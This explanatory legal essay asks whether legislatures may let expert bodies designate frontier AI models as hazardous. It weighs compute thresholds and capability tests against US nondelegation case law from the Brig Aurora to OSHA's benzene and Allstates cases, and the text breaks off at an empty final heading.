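# Can legislatures delegate AI hazard designation to expert bodies?

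## What is hazard designation, and why would a legislature hand it to experts?

Hazard designation is a formal finding, with binding legal consequences, that a particular substance, firm or AI model is dangerous. Regulators have long made such findings about drugs and workplace toxins. Lawmakers in several countries have now taken up the idea for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which statutes often identify by the computing power used to train them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if its actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

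Someone has to determine that the risk exists, and few legislators could do it themselves. Testing an advanced model takes specialists, and some governments now employ them in AI safety institutes, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department. A legislature may therefore want to write the law and let an expert body, a group inside or outside government that it trusts for its technical knowledge, decide whether the risk exists. This is a form of delegation, which means giving someone else the power to make decisions that bind people, and constitutions limit it.

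### The parts of a designation regime

A designation law has four parts. The legislature's standard states the danger that the law is meant to prevent. The trigger is the condition which, once someone finds it to exist, brings a binding measure into force. The law must also name the body that makes the finding, and it must fix the consequence. An invented statute of two sections has all four:

> 1. The purpose of this Act is to protect the public from AI models that create an unreasonable risk of mass death.
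> 2. If the AI Testing Board finds that a model gives people without scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon, the developer must withdraw the model within 48 hours.

Section 1 sets the standard. Section 2 requires withdrawal within 48 hours if the Board finds substantial help.

Changing one part alters how much power the others confer. If the trigger were instead that training the model took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, the Board would have little left to judge, since a developer can estimate that figure before training starts. If the Act let the Board withdraw any model it thought unreasonably risky, the Board would decide what counts as a danger as well as whether a given model poses it. If a finding led only to a published warning, few people would complain that the legislature had delegated too much. US courts similarly expect more guidance from Congress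 as the power it confers grows, a point that the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, draws from the case law in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*.

### Four degrees of delegation

The experts' finding can have more or less force, depending on what it obliges a public official to do. The invented Act could take any of these forms:

1. Advice: the Secretary decides whether to order withdrawal, and the Board may offer an opinion.
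2. Consultation: the Secretary must ask the Board before ordering withdrawal, but may then reject its view.
3. Binding finding: if the Board finds substantial help, the Secretary must order withdrawal.
4. Self-executing finding: the Board's finding itself brings the duty to withdraw into force, as in section 2 above, and no official needs to act.

AI laws and bills mostly give experts an advisory role. In the European Union, a scientific panel can alert the European Commission to a risky model, but the Commission decides. The AI Kill Switch Act, another US House bill of July 2026, provides for consultation with officials instead of scientists. The Homeland Security secretary would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence in issuing an emergency order, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

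In the United States, letting a private body move from consultation to binding findings is the legally risky step. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, says the rule lets private bodies advise as long as federal officials keep "decision-making authority".

Experts can have more or less power in practice than the formal degree of delegation suggests. A secretary with no testing staff has little basis for disagreeing with a board of specialists, so a duty to consult the board may work almost like a duty to obey it. And if an official always follows expert advice, advising on a vague standard can give experts more discretion than making self-executing findings on a narrow, measurable trigger. The precision of the trigger therefore matters as much as the formal degree of delegation.

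### Why constitutions limit delegation

Justice Neil Gorsuch's dissent in *Gundy v. United States* (2019) clearly explains the usual reasons for limiting what Congress can delegate. The Supreme Court case was about how far Congress could leave the registration of past sex offenders to the Attorney General. Because Gorsuch was dissenting, his proposed test for valid delegations is not the law.

One reason he gives is accountability. Voters know whom to blame for a law if the people they elected made it. If legislators can pass a problem to the executive, they can take credit for dealing with it and then blame the executive for whatever it does, while the executive blames them. Under the invented Act, a senator could take credit for making AI safe, then blame the Board if it withdrew a model that hospitals relied on.

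Fair notice is a separate concern. People should be able to learn a rule before they act, and Gorsuch argued that a slow, public legislative process tends to produce few, stable rules. A body that can change a rule on its own may do so while a developer is halfway through training a model. Finally, separation of powers keeps the power to make rules apart from the power to enforce them. A bill in the US Congress must pass two houses and usually needs the President's signature, which gives minorities a chance to block it, while a board needs only a majority of its own members to act. Justia's *Delegation of Legislative Power*, a commentary on the US Constitution, traces the American doctrine to separation of powers and due process, the guarantee of fair procedure.

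These concerns apply differently to a general rule, such as "No one may release a model that scores above 70 on this test," and to an order against one firm, such as "Company A must withdraw Model B." Gorsuch took legislative power to mean the power to adopt generally applicable rules for the future conduct of private persons. On that view, an order against one firm only applies a law, so letting an agency issue it does not transfer legislative power. The firm will instead complain about fairness, namely whether it saw the evidence and whether anyone heard its response.

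The distinction between individual findings and general rules is less clear for AI models. If the trigger is as loose as "substantial help", the Board's first few orders will show every other developer where the line is, so a series of individual findings will have the effect of a rule. General rules, in turn, may bind only a few firms. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten US firms produce frontier systems, so legislators can usually name everyone a rule will bind.

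### The case for delegating

In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by how many million theoretical operations they could perform per second. Commercial computers soon passed the threshold. The Institute for Law & AI recounts that the Clinton administration had to revise the threshold repeatedly and that the measure itself eventually became obsolete, which left the controls "ineffective at best" for several years.

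Most definitions of a frontier model rest on a similar number. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on the transparency of frontier developers, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25. The EU figure dates from 2023, and in April 2026 Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so. Fixed thresholds become outdated quickly because the industry keeps building larger models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 operations, and projected around 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Its scenarios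 for 2030 range from 61 to 528 models, but even the lowest count would mean that a threshold meant for a handful of unfamiliar systems covered dozens.

The same number can also miss dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, which drew much of its ability from reasoning at length when a user asked a question. Training compute does not measure that reasoning. They judge that o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen below the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that same month, yet it could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Developers can also stay under the threshold through distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a large one. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that the student can gain more capability per operation than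 it would from ordinary training.

The California Legislature acknowledged this problem in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), which state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Someone would then have to notice the need, and the legislature would have to pass another bill in another session.

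Speed is one reason to delegate, and the other is that a legislature lacks the means to test models. It can count computing operations as well as anyone, but finding out whether a model would help a novice build a weapon takes experiments. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends a two-stage system, in which a computing threshold selects models to examine and evaluations of dangerous capabilities then determine how they are treated. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, similarly treats the threshold as a filter that should trigger further scrutiny. A legislature can write the filter into a statute, but it cannot sensibly pass a new statute for each model the filter catches, so somebody else must determine whether those models are dangerous.

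This argument favours a government agency only if the agency has the relevant expertise. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe government's "dearth of technical expertise" in this field. That shortage helps to explain why the FRONTIER Act would rely partly on licensed outside assessors.

### Statutory and regulatory definitions

A legislature must also decide who defines the class of models subject to testing. A statutory definition is hard to enact and hard to change, but it has democratic legitimacy and withstands many legal challenges that can defeat a regulation. An agency can draw on specialists and amend its definition more easily. The Institute for Law & AI sees an advantage in putting a general definition in the statute and a more detailed one in a regulation that the agency keeps up to date. Broad descriptions of dangerous capability suit the statute, while specific tests and scores fit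 better in the regulation because they need frequent revision.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, used this two-layer design. It described the models of concern in words, for example models that substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make biological weapons, and directed the Commerce Department to set and update the technical conditions. In the meantime, a threshold of 10^26 operations applied. SB 1047 would have delegated less. From 2027 a state agency could have reset the number of operations, but a second condition, that training cost more than $100 million, would have stayed in the statute.

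Later bills have left even more of the decision to legislators. Earlier versions of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. The analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the removal of that power among the changes made in response to the bill's opponents. The state's Department of Technology instead makes yearly recommendations, which take effect only if the Legislature adopts them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A federal bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would let the energy secretary propose a new definition of the covered systems, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Requiring legislative approval protects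 accountability but gives up most of the speed that made delegation attractive.

Even a full delegation may be slower than its supporters hope. Before a US agency changes a regulation, it must usually publish a proposal, take public comments and answer them, which takes from several months to several years. White House review of economically significant rules adds several more months. Congress can shorten these steps by statute or set a deadline. An order about a single model generally avoids the rulemaking procedure, so designating models individually is faster, but it makes the protections the firm receives more important.

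The wording of the grant also matters because, since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, US courts no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. An agency that Congress has expressly told to define "frontier model" is in a stronger legal position than one that must argue Congress implied that authority. But express authority can be too narrow. The Institute warns that an agency that can only change a computing threshold might be unable to respond if another factor came to drive capability.

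Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that updating would fix such thresholds, because a poor proxy stays poor however often a regulator revises it. They propose that the law cover companies instead of models, for instance based on annual spending on AI research. A legislature could set that test with little technical help, but it would not identify which of the covered companies' models are dangerous.

### The case against delegating

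The first objection is that technical findings contain policy choices. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares three places to set a computing threshold. A threshold above the current frontier catches only future models with unpredictable abilities. One at the frontier may come too late for some dangerous capabilities, and one below it is the most cautious but may burden harmless developers. An engineer can say which models fall on each side of a threshold, but how many harmless firms the law should burden to catch one dangerous model is a question about values, and an engineer's answer to it deserves no more weight than anyone else's. Applying the phrase "substantial help" in the invented Act requires the same kind of choice. A legislature can reduce the problem by saying which error it fears more, though it cannot foresee every case.

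Capture is the worry that the regulated industry will come to control its regulator. Gorsuch's example is the New Deal statute under which President Roosevelt approved "codes of fair competition". A group of butchers, "possibly self-serving" in Gorsuch's phrase, wrote the code for New York poultry, which often made it a crime to let customers choose their own chickens. Capture is a clear danger in AI because much of the relevant expertise sits inside the companies that would face designation. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, confirmed that it was circulating a draft federal bill that would let laboratories pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*). A federal judge would make the final decision, which limits what a friendly evaluator could achieve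 but would do less about an evaluator who failed to report a danger.

Critics also fear the opposite error, that an official will use the power too freely. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, as saying that the bill's shutdown power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an emergency. The libertarian Cato Institute points to June 2026, when the federal government used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models. Cato says that the industry had no public standard for what made a model dangerous, and that the government relied on verbal evidence without a report from any expert-led evaluation. Cato expects a formal vetting agency to suffer from capture and politics too, but concludes that Congress should set up a regime bound by statute, because a known procedure with published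 reasons and a right of appeal is better than an improvised one. The episode therefore gives a legislature some reason to delegate openly and on stated terms.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, asks for similar protections around any restriction on a model: mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. These protections matter more as the legislature delegates more. Where experts only advise, the legislature can hold the official who signs the order accountable. Where the experts' finding takes effect automatically, no official has signed an order, so accountability depends entirely on the courts and the override.

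## Can a law take effect only when someone finds that a condition is met?

Yes, legislatures have long passed complete laws that take effect only when someone finds that a stated condition exists, and the US Supreme Court has accepted such laws since 1813. American lawyers call them contingent legislation, and Indian courts call them conditional legislation. The invented Act is an example, since the Board arguably makes no law if it only activates a duty that the statute already contains. The reasoning comes from three cases about foreign trade.

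### Three trade cases

In 1809 Congress banned imports from Britain and France, whose edicts during their war with each other interfered with American shipping. The ban lapsed on 1 May 1810, and Congress passed a conditional replacement that day. If either country changed its edicts so that they no longer violated American neutral commerce, "which fact the President of the United States shall declare by proclamation", the other had three months to do the same or the old ban would revive against it. President Madison proclaimed on 2 November 1810 that France had complied. Britain did not follow, so the ban on British goods revived on 2 February 1811. The brig Aurora, which had sailed from Liverpool in December, reached New Orleans that month, and the government seized its cargo.

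Joseph Ingersoll, the lawyer for the cargo's claimant, argued that Congress had given a proclamation the force of law. He also argued that merchants lacked notice, since they could not know before 2 February whether Britain would give way. The government's lawyer replied that Congress had transferred no legislative power and had "only prescribed the evidence" of a fact. The U.S. Supreme Court's *The Cargo of the Brig Aurora, Burnside, claimant, v. United States* (1813) upheld the forfeiture and rejected the delegation argument in one sentence. The justices saw no reason Congress should not revive the ban "either expressly or conditionally".

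A finding under such a law has legal force even if it turns out to be wrong. In April 1809, relying on an arrangement with the British diplomat David Erskine, Madison proclaimed that Britain had withdrawn its edicts. The ban then stopped applying to Britain. The British government later disowned the arrangement, and Madison had to revoke the proclamation.

The U.S. Supreme Court gave a fuller justification in *Field v. Clark* (1892). The Tariff Act of 1890 let sugar, molasses, coffee, tea and hides enter duty-free, and Congress wanted the countries that sold them to treat American goods well in return. The Act required the President to suspend the exemption for any such country whenever he was satisfied that it taxed American products in a way "he may deem to be reciprocally unequal and unreasonable". Congress had already fixed the duties that would then apply, such as three cents a pound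 on coffee and ten on tea. Importers of woollens, silk and cotton, who wanted refunds of their own duties, argued that this provision was void and made the whole Act void.

Justice John Marshall Harlan, writing for the majority, called the President the "mere agent of the lawmaking department to ascertain and declare the event". Congress had decided that the suspension should happen and what duties would apply during it, and the President chose only how long it lasted. Harlan also listed nearly a century of similar statutes, including one from 1866 that resembles a hazard designation in reverse. It banned imports of foreign cattle and hides but let the Treasury Secretary lift the ban for any country after determining that its exports would not tend to spread contagious disease.

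Justice Lucius Lamar and Chief Justice Melville Fuller agreed that the importers should lose but thought the suspension power unconstitutional. Lamar accepted the 1810 law because Congress itself had defined the event the President was to look for. The 1890 provision depended on what the President "may deem" unreasonable, which in Lamar's view gave the President part of the lawmaking power.

In the Tariff Act of 1922, Congress aimed to make import duties equal the difference between the cost of making a product at home and the cost in the main competing country. Because costs change, it told the President to adjust a duty, by no more than 50 percent, when an investigation showed that the duty no longer matched that difference. The Tariff Commission first had to investigate and hold a hearing with public notice. After it did so for barium dioxide, a chemical for which Germany was the main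 competitor, President Coolidge raised the duty from four cents a pound to six, the largest increase the Act allowed. The importer J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Company challenged the increase in court.

In *J. W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court upheld the increase. Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote that the cost difference might be hard to measure exactly, but that what Congress sought was "perfectly clear and perfectly intelligible". He held that a delegation is valid if Congress lays down "an intelligible principle" that the delegate must follow, and this is still the federal test. The President set the duties but had to consult the Commission first. Taft did not treat the Commission's role as essential, since he relied on *Field*, where the President had no such advisers.

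*Hampton* went beyond contingent legislation because Coolidge had determined a tariff rate, whereas Madison had only declared that an event had occurred. Taft compared the tariff to railway rates, which Congress had told a commission to keep "just and reasonable" without specifying any. On this reasoning, a delegate may exercise discretion as long as Congress has guided that discretion.

### The argument in steps

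Put in general terms, the case for contingent legislation runs as follows:

1. The legislature enacts a complete rule: if a certain condition exists, a certain consequence follows.
2. The finder investigates and reports whether the condition exists.
3. The consequence follows because the legislature commanded it, whatever the finder thinks of it.
4. The finder has therefore carried out the law without making any.

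The first step fails if the finder also chooses the consequence, as it would under an Act that let the Board impose "appropriate restrictions" on a dangerous model. The third step fails if the finder may decline to act. Harlan relied on the President's duty to suspend, so his reasoning does not fit a bill that merely permits an official to suspend a model. Such a bill needs the broader justification from *Hampton*, that Congress has guided the official's choice.

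The second step assumes that the condition is a fact, but Taft did not insist on this. He also accepted state laws that take effect only if the residents of a district vote for them, even though those voters are expressing a preference rather than finding a fact. He reasoned that the legislature had already used its power when it made the law depend on their vote. If so, almost anything could serve as a condition, including a board's opinion that a model should be removed. Judges who want tighter limits on delegation therefore have reason to care whether a finding is really factual.

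### Is dangerousness a fact?

"This model can help a novice build a pathogen" is a factual claim about cause and effect that researchers can test. They could set laboratory tasks for two groups of untrained people, give one group the model, and compare how many people in each group finish. Unless the statute answered these questions, the Board would have to decide how much training a novice may have, whether the comparison group gets an internet search engine, and whether a rise in success from 5 to 8 percent counts as help. That last decision is a policy choice. The Board would also have to judge how well success with the harmless organisms used in a safe experiment predicts success with a dangerous one, which is a scientific question the legislature could not settle.

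"This model is unacceptably dangerous" contains both a factual claim and a value judgement. Suppose every expert agrees that releasing a model would raise the yearly chance of an attack killing a million people from one in 100,000 to two in 100,000, which means ten extra expected deaths a year. One expert finds this intolerable, while another thinks the model's medical uses are worth the risk. Further experiments would not resolve their disagreement, so whichever of them sits on the Board decides part of what the law prohibits.

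Courts have not enforced this distinction strictly. Deciding whether a foreign tariff is "unreasonable" takes about as much judgement as deciding whether a risk is unacceptable, yet Harlan described a tariff's unreasonableness as a fact for the President to ascertain. Lamar objected that this was not a question of fact.

Most proposed AI triggers fall somewhere between the two:

| Example of a trigger | What the finder does | What the finder must still judge |
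|---|---|---|
| Training took more than 10^26 operations | Counts or estimates operations | Which training runs to add together |
| The model scores above 70 on a named biology test | Runs the test | How many attempts, and what tools, to give the model |
| Release would probably lead to a catastrophe within a year | Estimates a probability | Which scenarios to consider, and how far to trust thin evidence |
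| The model's risks outweigh its benefits | Estimates both and compares them | How much each harm and benefit matters |

If the Board may replace the test's questions or lower the pass mark, it can change which developers the law binds without learning anything new about their models. The statute therefore has to identify the test and the mark, or give the Board criteria for changing them.

Legislatures have long let forecasts trigger laws. The Treasury Secretary who lifted the cattle ban for a country had to predict that its animals would not spread disease, and an outbreak would soon have revealed a mistaken prediction. A forecast of an AI catastrophe is harder to check, because there is no record of past cases from which to estimate a frequency. And if the developer withdraws the model, nobody learns whether the catastrophe would have happened, so a court could examine the Board's reasons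 but could not compare its forecast with an outcome.

A trigger that requires weighing risk against benefit leaves the most discretion to the body making the finding. The 1922 tariff law also listed several considerations, including wages, the cost of materials and wholesale prices, but they all bore on a single difference in cost. Lives and scientific discoveries have no common unit unless the legislature provides one. Congress could instead limit the consequence of a finding, as it did in 1922 with the 50 percent cap. An AI statute might use a looser trigger for a 30-day suspension than for a permanent ban, so that a doubtful judgement by the Board would do less damage.

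### Practice in the 1790s

In his *Gundy* dissent, Justice Gorsuch would replace the intelligible principle test with a stricter one because, he argued, the framers expected Congress to settle policy itself. He would still let Congress make a rule depend on executive fact-finding. The practice of early Congresses would therefore bear on how far such triggers could go if the Court adopted his approach.

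Mortenson and Bagley (2021) contend in *Delegation at the Founding* that the founders recognised no ban on delegation, at least while Congress could oversee the power and take it back. Some of their best evidence comes from laws that let an official act on finding a danger. In 1794 Congress let the President stop every ship in American ports, while Congress was out of session, whenever "in his opinion, the public safety shall so require". Nobody in the recorded debate raised a constitutional objection. Supporters argued that Congress was slow and bad at keeping secrets, and that every ship would leave at the first rumour of an embargo. A developer that expected a suspension order might likewise hurry to publish its model.

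Two years later the House considered a bill to let the President decide where ships arriving from abroad should undergo quarantine, and for how long. Members disagreed about whether quarantine belonged to the states, and they struck the clause out. Although opponents were looking for constitutional arguments, no member argued that the clause unconstitutionally delegated power to the President. In 1798 Congress allowed the President to raise up to 10,000 troops if war broke out, or if there was "imminent danger" of an invasion "discovered in his opinion to exist". Albert Gallatin of Pennsylvania objected that this gave the President legislative power, but the House passed the bill by 51 votes to 40.

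Wurman, in *Nondelegation at the Founding* (2021), reads the same debates differently. Gallatin and others repeatedly said that Congress could not transfer its legislative power, and at most one member of the House suggested, in a vague remark, that Congress could delegate freely. Wurman argues that the defenders disputed only whether the principle applied to their bills. Both sides argue from silence, since Mortenson and Bagley rely on laws that drew no objection, while Wurman relies on the fact that nobody answered the objections by denying the principle. A lost vote is weak evidence either way, because members who supported the army bill could have thought that Gallatin's principle was wrong, or that it was right but did not apply.

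The two sides are closer on fact-finding triggers than their conclusions suggest. Wurman accepts the revival of the ban on British trade because the President was merely declaring facts that Congress had specified, and says that the Supreme Court upheld it on that ground. The 1813 opinion doesn't state that reasoning. The government's lawyer made the argument, and the Court adopted it explicitly only in *Field*. Wurman also defends an early law that let the President call out the militia to protect people on the frontier, and says that Congress need not have specified "a particular death toll". That concession supports drafting an AI trigger in words instead of numbers, though it concerns military force, where the President has constitutional powers of his own.

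Nicholas Parrillo's study of the 1798 federal tax on real estate partly answers the objection that embargoes and armies are special, because the tax was domestic and fell directly on private citizens. As Mortenson and Bagley summarise it, thousands of federal officers estimated the value of virtually all the property in the country, and boards of commissioners then revised the figures within each state "as shall appear to be just and equitable". No court could review the boards' decisions. Wurman calls it the strongest evidence that any founding-era nondelegation doctrine was weak, but replies that Congress had settled all the controversial political questions itself. As a precedent for AI, the tax shows officials making binding findings with some room for judgement, but not deciding what is dangerous. The tax applied whatever they found, and their findings affected only the amount.

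The Alien Friends Act, also of 1798, comes closer. It let the President expel any foreigner "he shall judge dangerous to the peace and safety" of the country, so he designated individuals with danger as the only standard. Madison, by then a member of the Virginia legislature, protested that the Act left everything to the President: "His will is the law." He argued that a law needs details, especially where it affects personal liberty. Mortenson and Bagley dismiss the delegation argument as idiosyncratic, noting that only two members of the House said anything like it and that the Act passed. Wurman takes the fact that three prominent men made the argument as evidence that the doctrine existed.

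The disagreement would matter most for a trigger such as "unacceptably dangerous". Wurman argues that Congress must decide "important subjects" and may leave the details to others, a distinction Chief Justice John Marshall drew in 1825. How much risk of mass death a country will tolerate is surely an important subject, so on this view Congress would have to set the acceptable level and the Board could only measure models against it. Mortenson and Bagley, in a reply to their critics, argue that an agency following Congress's instructions exercises legislative and executive power at once. On their account, the Board could set the level itself, as long as Congress had authorised it to and could withdraw the authority.

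## Have courts accepted hazard designations in other fields?

Federal courts apply the intelligible principle test from *Hampton*, and hazard designations have generally passed it. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that lets the Attorney General ban a new drug within weeks. Delegation challenges to the main workplace safety statute have also all failed, although the leading opinion in a case about benzene avoided the delegation problem by reading a limit into the statute.

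The Supreme Court restated the test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a case about a charge on telephone companies that subsidises service for poor and rural customers. Congress has to make clear the general policy an agency must pursue and the boundaries of its authority. The Court has struck down only two federal laws for breaching the nondelegation doctrine, the rule that Congress may not give away its legislative power. Both decisions came in 1935. One let the President ban certain oil shipments without indicating when he should, and the other was the statute behind the poultry code.

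### How the government lists a drug

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 places dangerous drugs in five lists, called schedules, and restricts or forbids making, possessing and distributing them. Schedule I carries the heaviest penalties. The Supreme Court, in *Touby v. United States* (1991), described how the Attorney General adds a drug:

1. The Attorney General asks the health secretary for a scientific and medical evaluation, and for a recommendation on whether to control the drug.
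2. If the secretary recommends against control, the process ends, because the Attorney General may not list the drug.
3. Otherwise the Attorney General considers eight factors, including the drug's potential for abuse, the evidence of its effects on the body and the risk of dependence.
4. The Attorney General makes the findings that the chosen schedule requires. For schedule I, these are that the drug has a high potential for abuse, has no currently accepted medical use in the United States, and lacks accepted safety even under medical supervision.
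5. The Attorney General gives public notice, takes comments and holds a hearing. Anyone harmed by the listing can then challenge it in a federal appeals court.

The health secretary's scientific and medical conclusions bind the Attorney General. This is the nearest federal model for giving experts a binding role in a hazard designation, but the health secretary can only block a listing. If the invented AI Act worked this way, the Board could protect developers by stopping the commerce secretary from withdrawing a model it thought harmless, but it could not protect the public by making the commerce secretary withdraw one it thought dangerous.

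Listing a drug typically took 6 to 12 months after law enforcement identified it. Traffickers exploited the delay by slightly altering the chemistry of banned drugs so that the existing lists did not cover the new versions. In 1984 Congress responded by allowing temporary listing where it was "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". For a temporary listing, the Attorney General had to consider only three of the eight factors: the drug's history and current pattern of abuse, the scope and significance of that abuse, and the risk to public health. The Attorney General also had to give only 30 days' notice instead of holding a hearing. The health secretary could comment on a temporary listing but not block it, so scientists had less power over these decisions. In the version of the law that reached the Supreme Court, a temporary order lasted a year, plus six months if permanent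 listing was under way, and nobody could challenge it directly in court.

### *Touby* and criminal penalties

In 1987 the Drug Enforcement Administration, using powers the Attorney General had passed to it, temporarily listed a stimulant known as Euphoria. While the order was in force, agents found a working drug laboratory in the home of Daniel and Lyrissa Touby. A jury convicted them of making the drug and conspiring to make it, and they were sentenced to 42 and 27 months in prison, according to the appeals court's ruling in *United States v. Touby* (1990).

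The Toubys conceded that "imminent hazard to the public safety" was an intelligible principle, and Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for all nine justices, thought nobody could plausibly argue otherwise. The Court had already accepted vaguer phrases, such as "excessive profits" and "fair and equitable" prices. The Toubys argued instead that Congress must give more specific guidance when breaking an agency's rule is a crime. O'Connor wrote that the Court's cases were "not entirely clear" on this and declined to decide it, because the law would meet the higher standard anyway. It required the Attorney General to find an imminent hazard, consider the listed factors, make the schedule I findings and give notice.

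An AI statute that sends people to prison for defying a designation would again raise the question of whether criminal penalties require a stricter test. The FRONTIER Act's phrase "imminent catastrophic risk" closely resembles the phrase in *Touby*, so it would probably suffice for a law with only civil penalties. A law with criminal penalties would be legally safer if it included factors and findings as detailed as those in the drug law. In *Consumers' Research* the Court refused to create a stricter test for taxes, which gives some reason to doubt that it would impose one for crimes, but prison threatens liberty in a way that taxes do not.

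The Toubys also objected that the same official could both ban a drug and prosecute people for making it. O'Connor answered that the separation of powers concerns the division of authority among the three branches. How Congress divides work within the executive branch is a policy choice, and both the Attorney General and the health secretary report to the President. On that reasoning, Congress could let one department both designate an AI model as hazardous and enforce the designation.

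Finally, they argued that the ban on judicial review left no court to check whether the Attorney General had obeyed Congress. The Court replied that the law only postponed a direct challenge, for up to 18 months, and that a defendant could contest the temporary order at trial. Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by Justice Harry Blackmun, thought the Constitution required that opportunity. This safeguard would be awkward for an AI company, which would have to defy the order and risk prosecution to find out whether the order was lawful.

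### Benzene and the finding of significant risk

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets the labor secretary set workplace standards that are "reasonably necessary or appropriate" to provide safe employment. For toxic materials, the secretary must choose the standard that best ensures, "to the extent feasible", that no employee suffers material harm to health. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets these standards for the secretary.

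By the mid-1970s researchers had shown that benzene, a component of motor fuel, could cause leukaemia at high exposures. OSHA's policy was to assume that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe unless proven otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could bear. In 1978 it cut the benzene limit from 10 parts per million in air to 1. OSHA estimated that employers would have to spend about $266 million on equipment, and by its figures about 35,000 employees would breathe less benzene. An industry witness calculated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA replied that it could not measure the benefit precisely and had to choose the most protective level.

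In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Supreme Court rejected OSHA's new limit on benzene exposure by five votes to four, with no majority agreeing on the reasons. Justice John Paul Stevens, in the leading opinion, reasoned that "safe" does not mean free of risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. OSHA therefore had to find that existing exposure posed a significant risk before it could tighten the limit. Without that requirement, OSHA could have imposed enormous costs over any of the thousands of suspected carcinogens in use. Stevens wrote that so sweeping a delegation might be unconstitutional, and he preferred a reading of the statute that avoided the problem.

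Stevens did not demand certainty. He wrote that one-in-a-billion odds of death from a drink of chlorinated water would plainly be insignificant, while a reasonable person might well act on one-in-a-thousand odds from regularly breathing petrol vapour. He left it to OSHA in the first instance to decide where in that millionfold range a risk became significant. So the opinion required a finding of significant risk but let the agency make the value judgement about what counts as significant, which the stricter theories of delegation would reserve to Congress.

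Justice William Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote and would have struck down the toxic-materials clause. He saw the central question as whether society should ever disregard the statistical possibility of future deaths because preventing them costs too much. He thought Congress was best suited to answer it but had avoided doing so by adding "to the extent feasible", which he called "a legislative mirage" that each member could interpret as he liked. In his view, the phrase gave the secretary no guidance on where to draw the line when no safe level was known, and gave courts no standard for reviewing the result.

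In the Supreme Court's *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), a case about cotton dust, the textile industry argued that OSHA had to weigh the costs of a standard against its benefits. The government responded that Congress had already struck that balance by putting workers' health first, as far as was feasible. The Court agreed, and by attributing the hard choice to Congress it partly answered Rehnquist's objection. In a 2001 opinion, the Court remarked that even Rehnquist would have upheld the clause if it had not allowed the agency to consider costs. An AI statute could avoid the same dispute by stating whether the Board may consider a model's benefits and, if so, what those benefits must outweigh.

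### Later challenges to the workplace law

One federal appeals court rejected a delegation challenge to the 1970 Act two years before the benzene decision, and another rejected one in 2011. In 2021 Allstates Refractory Contractors, an Ohio company fined $10,000 after a catwalk injury, challenged OSHA's power to set any permanent safety standards. It argued that the phrase "reasonably necessary or appropriate" did not limit the agency.

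In *Allstates Refractory Contractors, LLC v. Su* (2023), the Sixth Circuit upheld OSHA's power to set workplace safety standards by two votes to one. The majority found that the statute, as courts had interpreted it, let OSHA regulate only workplaces, only where there was a significant risk, and only as far as was feasible. It also read the statute's "may" as "must", which gave OSHA a duty to act when a hazard requires it. The majority thought it crucial, too, that Congress had fixed the penalties.

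Judge John Nalbandian dissented. He concluded from the 1935 cases that a valid delegation must either require the executive to find certain facts before it acts or set a standard precise enough to guide it, and he thought the 1970 workplace law did neither. The Regulatory Review called his approach radical. It threatens AI designation less than it threatens OSHA, however, because a trigger is the kind of required finding he thought the 1970 law lacked. If a law let officials restrict a model only after finding that it gave novices substantial help with a biological weapon, its defenders would have a good answer to his first objection.

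In July 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear *Allstates Refractory Contractors, LLC v. Su*. Justice Clarence Thomas (2024), dissenting, wrote that the Act might be the broadest delegation in federal law because it reached virtually every business in the country. Justice Neil Gorsuch also voted to hear the case. Thomas counted at least five justices who had shown interest in reconsidering the Court's approach. A year later two of them, Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined the six-justice majority that applied the existing test in the telephone subsidy case. Gorsuch, Thomas and Justice Samuel Alito dissented, so there is no sign yet of a majority for a stricter test.

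### The refrigerant case the Court declined in 2026

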